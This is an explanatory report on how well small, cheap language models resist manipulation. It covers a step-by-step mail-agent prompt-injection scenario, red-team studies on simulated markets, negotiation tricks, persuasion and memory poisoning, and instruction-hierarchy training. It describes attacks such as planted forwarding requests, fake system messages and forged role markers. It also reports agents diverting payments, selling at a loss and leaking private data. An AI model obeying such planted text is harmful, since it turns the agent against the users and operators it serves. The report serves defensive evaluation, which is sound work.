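# How well small, low-cost language models resist manipulation, and how to verify them before use

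## What small models do as agents, and how they are manipulated

A language model is a program that continues text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers that the developer adjusts during training. The largest models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more; small models have far fewer and cost far less to run. Besides chatbots, developers now use language models to build agents, which carry out a task over several steps by calling tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a payment system. Much of this work is routine, and companies give that part to cheap models, often with nobody watching each step. Such an agent reads a lot of text from strangers, some of whom write it to turn the agent against the people it works for.

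### Two meanings of "small"

No agreed parameter count separates small language models from large ones. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a paper by a group of Nvidia researchers, defines a small model as one that fits on a common consumer device and responds fast enough to serve one person's agent. As of 2025, the researchers were comfortable calling most models below 10 billion parameters small. A looser limit of roughly 20 billion also includes models that need a powerful workstation.

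Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish parameter counts, so for their products "small" can only mean the cheapest tier. Anthropic's product page *Claude Haiku 5.5* calls Haiku a "small model" but gives no size. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Luna* likewise describes an earlier model by its rank in the catalogue, as roughly corresponding to the "nano" tier of previous families.

Haiku 5.5 and Luna's successor, GPT-6 Luna, both cost $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. That is a hundredth of the price of GPT-6 Astra, the flagship OpenAI released in September 2026. Reading ten thousand emails of 500 tokens each would cost 50 cents, not counting the agent's own instructions and its output.

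Haiku 5.5 and Luna both cost more per token when prompts are long. According to Anthropic's developer page for Haiku 5.5, both prices rise fivefold once a prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens, to $0.50 for input and $2.50 for output. OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, gives $0.20 and $0.75 for long prompts to Luna. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*, puts Luna's threshold at 272,000 tokens. A prompt of 200,000 tokens costs ten cents on Haiku but two on Luna, because it is still below Luna's threshold. Agents reach these lengths more easily than chatbots do, because the software typically sends the task's history again at every step.

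A model's price is a poor guide to its size. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by roughly 80% in July 2026, while cheap Chinese models were putting pressure on the whole market (Axios, *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices*, 2026). According to Willison (2026), OpenAI attributed the saving to better load balancing and to finding computation it could skip, prepare in advance or run in parallel. A price table in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) lists more than one price for some models. DeepSeek charged twice as much for V4.1-Flash at peak hours as off-peak, and Meta listed Muse Spark 1.2 and 1.3 at $1.25 for input and, under a "Contributor" label, at $0.10.

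A model in the cheapest tier may have well over 20 billion parameters, and nobody outside the company can check. Its training can also differ from that of a small downloadable model. OpenAI says in *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* that it trained Luna with methods similar to Astra's. Results from a downloadable model with 8 billion parameters therefore may not hold for Luna or Haiku.

### The work, and the case for giving it to small models

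Anthropic recommends Haiku 5.5 for classifying and summarising text, for live customer support, for filling in forms in a browser, and for work as a subagent, which does part of a task for another model and reports back. A larger model plans the job and gives parts of it to many copies of Haiku running in parallel. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* offers Luna for "focused, high-volume tasks", which Franzen lists as summarization, extraction and straightforward questions. Developers already use Luna for more than this. In a September 2026 post on the price war between AI companies, Willison reported moving the public demonstration of a data agent to Luna. The agent writes database queries and builds small web applications.

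The Nvidia researchers had made the general case for small models a year before these prices. They argue that an agent uses only a small part of what a large model can do, because long prompts confine the model to a few repeated jobs in a fixed format. A small model, they say, can learn such a job from 10,000 to 100,000 logged examples in a few hours of processor time. As evidence that small models are capable, they cite Microsoft's Phi-2, which has 2.7 billion parameters and matched 30-billion-parameter models on commonsense reasoning and code generation while running about 15 times faster. They also cite Salesforce's xLAM-2-8B, which beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 at calling tools. By their figures, serving a 7-billion-parameter model costs between a tenth and a thirtieth as much as serving one with 70 to 175 billion parameters. They would use large models sparingly, for open conversation and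 difficult reasoning.

The researchers looked at three open-source agents and estimated that specialised small models could reliably handle about 40% of the model calls in Open Operator, which automates workflows, 60% in MetaGPT, which imitates a software company, and 70% in Cradle, which operates programs from screenshots. These estimates are judgments about the kinds of call each agent makes. The researchers report no trial in which they swapped the models and measured the results.

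They also answer the objection that a large model will always understand language better than a small one of the same generation. They reply that fine-tuning (further training on the job itself) can make the small model reliable enough for the job, and that agents break problems into pieces too simple for deep understanding to matter. A second objection is that a big provider serving everyone from one data centre could undercut a company that runs its own small model, and they say this is unsettled. The price cuts of 2026 strengthen that objection but do little to weaken the practical conclusion, since what the big providers now sell for ten cents is itself their smallest tier. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, also recommends small models by default and reserves large ones for hard cases, including "safety-critical judgment".

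The Nvidia argument does not consider attackers. Its proponents use "behavioral alignment" to mean output in the format that the surrounding code expects, and by reliability they mean reliability on ordinary input. Sorting mail is too simple to need a large model, as long as no message is written to manipulate the model that reads it.

### One mailbox, step by step

Suppose an accounting firm connects a small model to an employee's mailbox as an agent. The firm is the operator because it sets up the agent, and the employee is the user. The agent has tools to open messages, file them in folders, and forward them.

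1. The firm writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the software places ahead of everything else. It tells the agent to file mail by client and to forward invoices to the bookkeeper.
2. The employee asks the agent to sort the morning's mail. The software joins the system prompt, the descriptions of the tools and the request into one sequence of tokens and sends it to the model.
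3. The model produces a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and a message. The model cannot open anything itself. The software reads the call, fetches the message and adds its text to the end of the sequence.
4. The fourth message comes from a stranger. Below an ordinary enquiry it has a line addressed to any AI assistant handling the mail, asking it to forward recent client statements to an outside address.
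5. The model continues the sequence. It may produce a call that files the message under enquiries, or a call that forwards the statements.
6. The software carries out whichever call it gets. The forwarding call has the correct format and comes from an agent with permission to forward mail, so the mail server accepts it. The employee comes back to a tidy mailbox.

The trouble arises at the fifth step because the model receives instructions and data as one stream of text. The software inserts markers to show which text came from the operator, the user or a tool, but these markers are tokens like any others, and they influence the model's output only as far as the model was trained to use them. A database can accept a command and its values through separate channels, so that a customer's name never runs as a command, whatever characters it contains. An ordinary language model instead computes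 each new token from all the text before it, so a sentence in an email enters the computation in the same way as a sentence in the system prompt.

Training a model to ignore every instruction outside the user's own message would make it much less useful. For example, when a client writes to ask for the March figures, the employee wants the agent to send them. Coding agents take their rules from files in the project they work on. OpenAI notes that GPT-6 Astra can be more sensitive to instructions in such files, and "strongly" recommends that developers audit them. A good agent has to follow some of the requests it finds and disregard others, depending on where they come from and what the user is trying to do. The firm could also remove the forwarding tool, which would protect the statements whatever the model produced.

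### Who attacks, and who gets hurt

Manipulation, in the broad sense, is any input designed to make a model act against the wishes of its operator or user. The stranger's email is an example of prompt injection, which means putting instructions in a model's input to displace its real task. This injection is indirect because the instructions are in content that the agent reads while doing its task. Other kinds of manipulation differ in who carries them out and whom they harm.

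| Kind | Who attacks | How | Who is usually harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection | An outsider | Instructions in an email, web page, file or tool result | The user or the operator |
| Direct prompt injection | The user | Instructions in the user's own message that displace the operator's | The operator |
| Jailbreak | The user | A request framed so that the model does what its developer trained it to refuse | Third parties, sometimes the user |
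| Ordinary persuasion | Anyone whose words reach the model | False claims, urgency, flattery, repeated pressure | Whoever relies on the agent |

Direct injection and jailbreaks can use the same wording. Direct injection makes a model break a rule set by its operator, such as a limit on the refunds a support agent may grant, while a jailbreak makes it break one set by its developer, such as a refusal to help with a weapon. Persuasion needs no hidden command. For example, an email might falsely say that a supplier has changed its bank details, and an agent that believes it will update the payment record. A human clerk could make the same mistake, and a filter that searches for instructions to AI systems would not catch the email.

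The table also shows why a model can be good at refusing misuse and bad at resisting hijacking. When a user asks for help with a poison, the harm is visible in the request, and the model has to recognise it and decline. Forwarding an email looks harmless, and the employee might ask for it ten times a day. The stranger's request is wrong only because of where it came from, so the model has to keep track of who asked for what. A model could therefore refuse every question about poisons and still send the client statements away. Another model might answer anything its user asks, yet stick to that user's task and ignore every planted instruction.

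Testers measure refusal and resistance to hijacking with different experiments. To test refusal, they send harmful requests and count how often the model complies. They usually add harmless requests that sound alarming, to catch a model that refuses too much. To test resistance to hijacking, they give the agent an innocent task in a simulated mailbox or browser, plant an instruction in the emails or web pages, and check whether the agent achieves the attacker's goal and whether it still completes the user's task. Anthropic reports safety results for Haiku 5.5 in several categories, but a firm that wants a mail agent learns little from the refusal scores.

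### Counting successful attacks

The usual measure of hijacking is the attack success rate, which has two forms that people often confuse. The rate per attempt is the share of all attempts that succeed. The rate per scenario is the share of test scenarios (each pairing one task with one attacker's goal) in which at least one attempt succeeds.

The success rate per attempt can differ greatly from the rate per scenario, which is the share of scenarios where at least one attempt succeeds. If 100 scenarios get ten attempts each and 50 of the 1,000 attempts succeed, the rate per attempt is 5%. The rate per scenario is also 5% if the successes all fall in five scenarios, but it is 50% if they fall in 50 different ones. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, or about 40% for ten attempts at 5%.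 Real attempts are seldom independent. An adaptive attacker, which may be a person or a program, changes the attack in response to what the target does, so the formula can badly understate the danger.

The rate per attempt is the better guide for a firm worried about one mass mailing that hits thousands of inboxes once, but the rate per scenario matters more if an attacker wants that firm's statements in particular and can write every day. Both rates can overstate resistance, especially in weak models, because an attack counts as failed if the agent starts to follow the planted instruction but botches the tool call.

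Each figure also applies to only one surface (the kind of environment in which the attack happens, such as coding, browsing or tool use) and one configuration, meaning the model's version, system prompt, tools, reasoning effort, numerical precision (how finely the computer stores the parameters) and safeguards. Developers can change a configuration without noticing. Willison found that they can switch reasoning off in Luna but not in Haiku 5.5. Luna can call functions through Chat Completions, one of OpenAI's two main programming interfaces, only with reasoning switched off, but it can reason and use tools together through the other, Responses. Two firms could both use GPT-6 Luna to sort their mail, yet have agents that behave quite differently when a stranger's message arrives. Each firm would need its own behaviour profile, a set of rates measured for its configuration under normal and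 hostile input. Pre-deployment verification is the set of tests and checks, including that profile, that an operator uses to decide whether to put the configuration to a given use.

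## The view that small models should not handle untrusted content

The accounting firm's mail agent breaks a rule in the documentation for OpenClaw, open-source software that lets people run a personal agent on their own computer and give it orders through chat apps. The documentation page *Prompt injection* tells users to choose the newest and best model for any agent that can run tools or access files or networks. It tells them not to use "older/weaker/smaller tiers" for agents with tools or for untrusted inboxes, which strangers can write to. A highlighted note calls the risk of prompt injection with such models "often too high".

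OpenClaw allows exceptions to this rule. It considers a small model usually fine for a personal assistant that only chats, has no tools and takes input from people its owner trusts. If a small model must have tools, OpenClaw recommends making them read-only, running the agent in a sandbox (an isolated environment), keeping most files out of its reach, and switching off web search and browsing unless the user tightly controls what it reads. OpenClaw considers even a strong model insufficient on its own. It calls the choice of model the "first and cheapest layer" and wants hard limits on tools as well, because attackers who adapt have broken state-of-the-art defences more than 80% of the time.

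"Cheapest" is fair for a single user. Haiku 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna can read ten thousand emails for 50 cents, while GPT-6 Astra would cost about $50. That is little to pay if it prevents one leak of client statements. A company that sorts ten million emails a day would pay $50,000 a day instead of $500, and it would want good evidence for the rule before spending that much.

### Why small models might be easier to hijack

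OpenClaw asserts the difference without explaining it. One likely cause is safety training, since the developer of a small downloadable model may spend very little on it. *Beyond the Tip of Efficiency* (2025), a study of 15 small models, found that they varied widely in how often they complied with harmful requests. Averaged over five sets of requests, Llama3.2-1B complied with 2.0% and TinyLlama-1.1B, which is almost the same size, with 63.8%. These figures measure refusal rather than resistance to hijacking. Still, someone who picks a small model for its size and price could easily end up with one that refuses very little.

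Small models may also be easier to manipulate because, with fewer parameters, they have less capacity to keep track of who asked for what while doing a task. None of the experiments below isolates that ability, so this explanation is still a guess.

Models that people run on their own servers have a related weakness in the software around them. Some of this software treats message markers typed into an email as real, so a stranger can forge a message from the operator. OpenClaw removes such text before the model receives it. According to OpenClaw, OpenAI and Anthropic do their own cleaning. A large downloadable model on the same server would be just as exposed, but most people can only afford to run small ones.

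A third possible cause is that low-cost agents often act with little or no reasoning. When a model writes out intermediate steps before a tool call, it can compare a planted instruction with what the user asked for. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested two variants of Kimi K2, a large Chinese model, by replaying about 2,400 attacks that had each already worked on at least one model. The attacks succeeded 35% of the time against the variant without reasoning and 30% against the one with it, so reasoning seems to help, but only a little.

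### A simulated market

The experiment that best supports OpenClaw's rule took place in a simulated market. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft built an environment where some agents shop for customers and others sell for businesses. The main market had 100 fictional customers and 300 fictional businesses, which were either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. A customer's agent searches for businesses, exchanges messages with them, receives proposals and pays for one. The agent is instructed to get every item and amenity on the customer's list, such as a particular dish and outdoor seating, at the lowest price. The purchase satisfies the customer only if it includes everything on the list.

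The researchers then let some businesses cheat in their own descriptions, which the shopping agent reads in its search results. This makes the market a test of indirect manipulation, much like the stranger's email. Microsoft speaks of six strategies, but one of them is an honest description that serves as the control. The five attacks were:

- fake credentials, such as awards and certifications
- fake popularity, with invented reviews and customer numbers
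- scare stories about food poisoning at competitors
- a basic prompt injection, which told agents always to choose this business
- a strong prompt injection, which posed as an emergency system message and accused competitors of crimes and contamination

Only the last two give the model orders. The others are ordinary persuasion.

| Shopping agent's model | Persuasion | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
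| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost no effect | Almost no effect |
| GPT-4.1 | Little effect | Little effect |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little effect | Strong version diverted some payments |
| GPT-4o | Some effect | Diverted all payments |
| GPT-OSS-20b | Fake credentials and popularity raised payments to the cheat | Diverted all payments |
| Qwen3-4B | Fake credentials and popularity raised payments to the cheat | Diverted all payments |
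| Qwen3-14b | Too few payments to judge | Too few payments to judge |

The claim that injection diverted every payment comes from the accompanying blog post, Microsoft Research's *Magentic Marketplace*. Bansal and colleagues write only that injection "often" had this effect. They counted the payments that reached the cheating business, out of a possible three, and ran each condition five times. Each result therefore seems to rest on few purchases, which is enough to distinguish a model that always fails from one that almost never does, but not enough to rank the models that resisted manipulation.

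A model can seem to resist manipulation because it is bad at the task. Qwen3-14b, for example, paid little to dishonest businesses, but it paid little to honest ones too. It sometimes stopped before paying, sometimes bought from one business after another without comparing them, and sometimes criticised its own mistake while making it. The smaller, more recent Qwen3-4B could complete purchases, and it paid the dishonest businesses.

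Competence at the job did not protect a model from manipulation either. When all the businesses were honest, GPT-OSS-20b got better results for restaurant customers than GPT-4o did. A company that tested it only under those conditions would have had good reason to deploy it. Nvidia's researchers base their case for small models on this kind of ordinary competence, and these results support that case only when businesses are honest.

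Some of the weaknesses appeared even when no seller lied. When three identical businesses appeared in a list, Qwen3-4B chose the third one 57.1% of the time among restaurants and 66.7% among contractors, while GPT-4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose almost evenly. But every model that managed to buy, including the larger ones, took the first proposal it received between 60% and 100% of the time, so a dishonest seller could gain a lot just by answering fast.

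### Coffee beans and invented treaties

*Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents* (Huang, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from Microsoft, reduced the market to one buyer and one seller. The seller has ten coffee beans and values each at $4. The buyer has $30 and values each bean at $8. Any price between $4 and $8 per bean leaves both better off. A seller that accepts less than $4 would have done better to walk away. The two agents have five turns to agree.

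To find attacks that human testers would not think of, the researchers gave a language model 2,500 Wikipedia articles on subjects from negotiation to Soviet history. The model turned each article into about 12 bargaining tactics, for roughly 30,000 in all. Many were absurd. One buyer cited an international treaty that capped the price of coffee, and another claimed that a mathematical property of its payment software prevented it from offering more.

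When GPT-5.1 was both buyer and seller and used no special tactics, all 1,000 negotiations ended at a price that suited both sides. When the buyer used the tactics, a GPT-5.1 seller took a loss in 0.5% of negotiations, a Gemini 2.5 Flash seller in 0.2%, and a Qwen3-4B seller in 17.1%. The Qwen3-4B seller sometimes gave up nearly everything it had.

Huang and colleagues suspect that safety training covers the tricks that work on people, since people write the training data, judge the answers and design the tests. The models handled familiar tactics such as appeals to authority well. But they had no learned response to an invented treaty, and a model trained to be helpful tends to go along with it. That would explain why even GPT-5 lost occasionally, but not why Qwen3-4B lost 34 times as often.

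Part of Qwen3-4B's 17.1% may have little to do with manipulation. Huang and colleagues report a baseline without tactics only for GPT-5, and a model with 4 billion parameters might sometimes sell below cost even to an honest buyer. The seller's owner loses money either way, but a firm deciding how to protect its agent would want to know the cause, because a simple price check would stop both kinds of bad sale, while more safety training might fix only one.

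### Four open models and three kinds of attack

Microsoft's experiments included only a few small models. *Adversarial Reasoning Manipulation in Small Language Models*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, tests four open-source ones. The researchers ran each model on a 300-sample benchmark in the same standard agent loop, in which the model alternates between reasoning and tool calls. They used direct prompt injection, memory poisoning (planting false entries in the notes an agent keeps for later) and "stealth" attacks that spread the manipulation over several turns. On average, the attacks succeeded 52.1% of the time.

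The attack success rates for the most and least susceptible models differed by 23.5 percentage points. If 52.1% is the plain average of the four models' rates, the lowest rate was between 34% and 46%. At least a third of the attacks would then have succeeded against even the most resistant model, which is too many for an agent with access to a mailbox.

The researchers read the gap as evidence that the quality of instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests, matters most. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, because the scores of four equally susceptible models would rarely span more than about ten points if each model faced all 300 samples. But the study tested only four models, and they differ in more than their tuning. It also included no large model for comparison, which seriously limits what it can show about whether small models are worse.

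Large models also do badly against one of the three attacks. *Sleeper Memory Poisoning* (2026) tested whether attackers could make assistants store invented facts about their users. The attacks succeeded up to 99.8% of the time with GPT-5.5 and 95% with Kimi-K2.6. When an assistant later retrieved a false memory, it took the action the attacker wanted in 60% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. Moving an agent from a small model to GPT-5.5 would therefore do little to protect it from poisoned memories.

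The ICML study also tested a partial remedy, a small model trained to judge whether an agent was under attack. It reached an F1 score of 0.872 and added 7.2% to the running time. (F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect.) Simpler statistical classifiers scored nearly as well and added almost no running time. A detector at this level would still miss some attacks, so it would reduce the 52.1% without making these models safe.

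### Talking a model into it

The fake reviews in Microsoft's market worked on small models much as they are meant to work on people. *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), a University of Pennsylvania study, tested this kind of influence on GPT-4o mini, a low-cost OpenAI model. For each of seven principles of persuasion from the psychologist Robert Cialdini, such as authority, scarcity and shared identity, the researchers wrote one request that used the principle and a similar one that did not. The requests asked the model to insult the user or to explain how to make a restricted substance.

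Across 28,000 conversations, persuasion raised compliance from 33.3% to 72.0%. The effect depended heavily on the persuasion principle used. When the user said that a famous AI developer, rather than an unknown person, had promised the model would help, compliance with the insult request rose from 32% to 72%. Asking first for a milder insult raised it from 19% to 100%. Doing the model a favour raised it only from 12% to 23%.

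*Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), a larger replication, tested the newer models Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all from their developers' cheaper lines and all with reasoning switched on. The requests concerned only six regulated substances, with 500 conversations for every combination of model, substance, principle and wording, or 126,000 in total. Persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. The effect was positive in all 21 pairings of model and principle, and statistically significant in 19.

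Some effects are much larger than the averages. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication, describes a pair of prompts that asked Haiku 4.5 for instructions to make a steroid. The model complied 6% of the time when a stranger asked and 66% of the time when the person asking was "your sister".

The rise of 16 points is much smaller than the earlier rise of 39. Reasoning can't be credited with all of the difference, because the researchers also changed the models and dropped the easy request for an insult. They report that the models sometimes named the tactic in their reasoning, such as flattery, which suggests that reasoning helps somewhat. The 35.3% baseline is not a typical rate, because the researchers deliberately chose substances for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied, so that persuasion could have an effect.

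These experiments support a narrower claim than OpenClaw's. They show that cheap models, including recent ones with reasoning switched on, yield to social pressure, but not that expensive models yield less, because they included no expensive models. The pressure also came from users trying to get forbidden information, so Microsoft's market is a closer match for a mail agent.

### Size, age or training

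GPT-4o doesn't fit this view well. It was OpenAI's flagship when it came out in 2024, yet prompt injection diverted its payments as completely as those of a model with 4 billion parameters. Huang and colleagues avoid this problem by listing it among the "smaller models", but OpenAI has never published its size, so the label is hard to justify except by pointing to the model's poor result.

Age is a better explanation for the failure of GPT-4o, which was more than a year old when Microsoft tested it. It does not explain the other two failures, because GPT-OSS-20b and the tested version of Qwen3-4B both came out in the summer of 2025, a few months after GPT-4.1, which resisted manipulation well. Those failures come from some mixture of size and training, but we cannot separate the two from the marketplace results. A low-priced model can also resist manipulation well, as Gemini 2.5 Flash, from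 Google's cheaper line, did in the market, and it did best of all with the coffee beans.

OpenClaw's wording partly avoids the problem, since it warns against "older" and "weaker" models as well as smaller ones. Its rule would exclude GPT-4o for its age alone. The advice to buy the best tier is harder to defend, because OpenClaw's own evidence counts against it. OpenClaw cites a public competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models. In most scenarios, they also had to keep the agent's final answer from revealing the attack. Attempts succeeded 1.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's cheapest model, and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the top of Google's range. A buyer choosing between these two by tier would have picked the model that attackers hijacked more than six times as often.

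OpenClaw points out that the more capable Anthropic models resisted attacks better. Across all 13 models, however, Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link between resistance and capability, as measured by a difficult science test. The correlation between test score and attack success was −0.31, and with so few models, a correlation that strong would appear by chance about three times in ten. They concluded that a model's family and how its developer trained it matter more than capability.

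A defender of the rule can reply that users can see a model's tier and release date but not how it was trained. A rough guide may be better than none for someone who will never run a test. The rule is most reliable for small models that people download and run themselves. GPT-OSS-20b, Qwen3-4B and the four models in the ICML study all failed at rates that should rule them out for an agent that reads strangers' messages and can move money or forward files. The evidence is much weaker for the big developers' cheap tiers, and a blanket ban would exclude Haiku 4.5 while allowing Gemini 2.5 Pro.

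A bigger model also doesn't remove the need for OpenClaw's other precautions. In Microsoft Research's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, hostile counterparties got GPT-5.4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3 Flash to accept worse meeting times for the people these models represented. Claude Sonnet 4.6 more often refused to deal with the counterparties. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) tested a platform where agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-class models. A single message got all six agents in a test group to hand over private data and pass the message on.

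## The view that training, not size, decides resistance

OpenClaw's rule fails when a cheap model resists manipulation better than an expensive one. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, resisted better than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some security researchers expect such results because they think resistance depends on how much the developer trained the model to resist, and much less on the model's size. "Training recipe matters more than benchmark score," writes Dziemian (2026) in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, a summary of the competition that included both models. F5, which sells network security, goes further and writes that Haiku 4.5 "proves enterprise-grade security doesn't require enterprise-grade budgets". If they are right, the accounting firm can keep its cheap mail agent, provided it buys from a developer that trained the model to resist manipulation.

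### What it costs to break a cheap model

The Adversarial Cost to Exploit benchmark (ACE) measures how much an automated attacker spends on tokens trying to breach an agent. Its makers reported results for six agents that were configured identically except for the model (zachdotai, 2026). Breaching the agent that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 cost $10.21 on average, compared with $1.15 for GPT-5.4 Nano and less than $1 each for Gemini Flash-Lite, DeepSeek v3.2, Mistral Small 4 and Grok 4.1 Fast. The makers class all six as budget models, so a rule based on price tier would have treated them alike.

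A dollar figure is useful because attackers also weigh cost against gain. A thief who expects to gain $5 from an agent would lose money attacking Haiku 4.5 and make money attacking Nano. But the thief needs to find a working message only once. If a thousand firms run the same agent and the message works on all of them, the $10.21 cost comes to about a cent per firm. Even the best result here would not protect client statements from an attacker who wants them.

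The six figures are also too rough and too old to be a good basis for choosing a model today. Smith's *Claude Haiku 4.5 Costs $10.21 to Breach, 10x Harder Than Rivals* identifies the benchmark's maker as Fabraix, a security firm. Fabraix sells this kind of measurement to companies that run agents, so it gains when models look very different from one another. The April 2026 announcement describes the benchmark as early work with a method that is expected to change. Newer models, including Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna at the top of the table, have since superseded the ones tested.

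*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, found an even wider spread among expensive models. It estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, and the costs differed more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol for less than an estimated $14,000, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were far cheaper to jailbreak. All four are flagship models, so small size can't explain the weak results. However, the test measured refusal rather than resistance to hijacking, and it ranked each developer's safeguards as a whole, which may include filters outside the model.

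### A public competition in late 2025

The competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran in late 2025 and reported in March 2026 is closer to the mail agent's situation. In each scenario, the attacker could insert text in one place the agent would read, such as an email, a comment in a code file or the sidebar of a web page. Of the 41 scenarios, 18 involved ordinary tools, 15 coding and 8 operating a computer from screenshots. Attackers could see the conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action they had to make the agent take, which is more than a real attacker usually knows. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent took the action, and a language model then graded the agent's final answer for anything that would alert the user.

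The organisers hid the models' names, so participants could not single out a developer. They also asked developers to turn off any separate filters, so the results reflect the models themselves.

About 3.2% of all attempts succeeded. Within Anthropic's family, the rate fell from Haiku 4.5's 1.3% to 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5, the lowest of all 13 models. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 8.5% was the highest. Counted per scenario, attackers succeeded at least once against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. (The organisers left four pilot scenarios out of this count.)

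Several comparisons support the view that training, not size, decides resistance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the reasoning version of Kimi K2 both score around 85% on a difficult science test, yet attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% of the time against Kimi. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite resisted better than Nova 1 Premier, an older model whose name suggests a higher tier. The researchers also replayed 2,679 attacks that had each worked on some model. Of these, 53% worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, which has 235 billion parameters, and 2.5% worked on Opus 4.5.

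The weak correlation between science-test scores and attack success supports this view less than it appears to. With so few models, the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.7, a strong link, to about +0.3, a slight link in the other direction. Test scores also don't measure size, which most of the developers keep secret. UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, describes an earlier competition that addressed size more directly. Participants submitted 1.8 million attacks, and the organisers built a benchmark from the best and ran it on 19 models. They found "limited correlation" between resistance and a model's size, capability or the amount of computing it does while answering.

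Some features of the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues could have distorted the ranking. Fifty people produced about 88% of the activity, so the habits of a few skilled attackers strongly affect the results. The researchers ran each attack only once, although the same attack often fails on a second try. Haiku 4.5 had reasoning on while most other models, including Sonnet and Opus, had it off, which may have helped Haiku a little. Anthropic proposed the competition and commented on its design, and its models did best overall. Attackers are unlikely to have favoured particular models, because the models' names were hidden, but Anthropic may have trained its models on similar scenarios beforehand.

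### Size is mixed up with everything else

Even if all of these numbers are correct, they may not show that training decides resistance, because Haiku 4.5 may have beaten GPT-5.4 Nano simply by being bigger. The two models come from different companies, which used different data and training methods and probably different numbers of parameters. "Budget" also covers a wide range of models. Princeton's page on *Claude Haiku 4.5 (October 2025)* lists it at $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, ten times what Haiku 5.5 costs now. Haiku was Anthropic's only cheap line, whereas OpenAI sold a GPT-5.4 mini above Nano.

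Testing every model with the same attacks doesn't solve this problem. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025) did this with attacks collected from a large crowd, which removes differences in the attackers' effort but not differences between the models. In the Claude results, resistance even rose with each step up the range, which gives the critic some support.

Researchers have to change one model's training and measure its resistance again to separate the effect of training from the effect of size. Several groups have done this, and their results are the best evidence for the view.

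### Teaching a model whose instructions count

In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) retrained GPT-5-Mini, a cheaper model, to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks text by its source. The system prompt comes first, followed by messages from the application's developer, messages from the user, and then tool outputs.

They define the ranking exactly. Start with the set B₀ of all possible responses and go through the sources from the top. If Cᵢ is the set of responses that satisfy source *i*, then

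Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if that intersection contains anything, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

The model follows instructions from a lower-priority source only when they don't conflict with those from a higher-priority one. For example, if the system prompt forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it, the model refuses.

Training then proceeds in a loop:

1. The researchers write a simple task with a high-ranking instruction, an empty slot for a lower-ranking message, and a short program that checks whether a response obeyed the instruction.
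2. A second language model, with its safety training removed, writes a message for the slot that is meant to make GPT-5-Mini break the instruction. It tries its message on the current version of GPT-5-Mini, sees the result and revises, up to a fixed number of tries.
3. GPT-5-Mini responds several times to the finished prompt, and the program marks each response as a pass or a fail.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the parameters so that responses like the passing ones become more likely.

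A model could score well on such tasks by refusing everything that mentions a password. The researchers therefore included harmless requests that look forbidden, where refusing counts as failure. When they left these out, the model's average helpfulness score on safety-related conversations was 0.61 instead of 0.77.

Average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. The researchers also paid 127 people to attack the models, with a bounty for success. The attackers broke GPT-5-Mini on 36.2% of tasks before the training and 11.7% after it, although they made more attempts per task the second time. The retrained model did slightly worse in other areas. For example, its answers beat those of an older OpenAI model in 66% of comparisons, down from 71%. The number of parameters stayed the same, so size cannot explain the improvement.

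Most of these tasks set a user's instructions against an operator's, so they are examples of direct injection. The benefit also carried over to planted instructions. On OpenAI's internal set of such attacks, GPT-5-Mini's score rose from 44% to 100%, but those attacks were fixed in advance and did not adapt to the new model. On a public benchmark, the gain was only three points. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) likewise reports that training on varied, artificial conflicts improves behaviour in realistic use, even when nobody would write such prompts in practice.

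The ranking rule leaves a gap that matters to the accounting firm. If the firm's system prompt contains no rule about outside addresses, the stranger's request to forward client statements conflicts with no written instruction, and under a literal reading of the ranking rule the model should comply. The model has to infer that the employee, who only asked for tidy mail, would not want the statements forwarded.

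### Training against an attacker that learns

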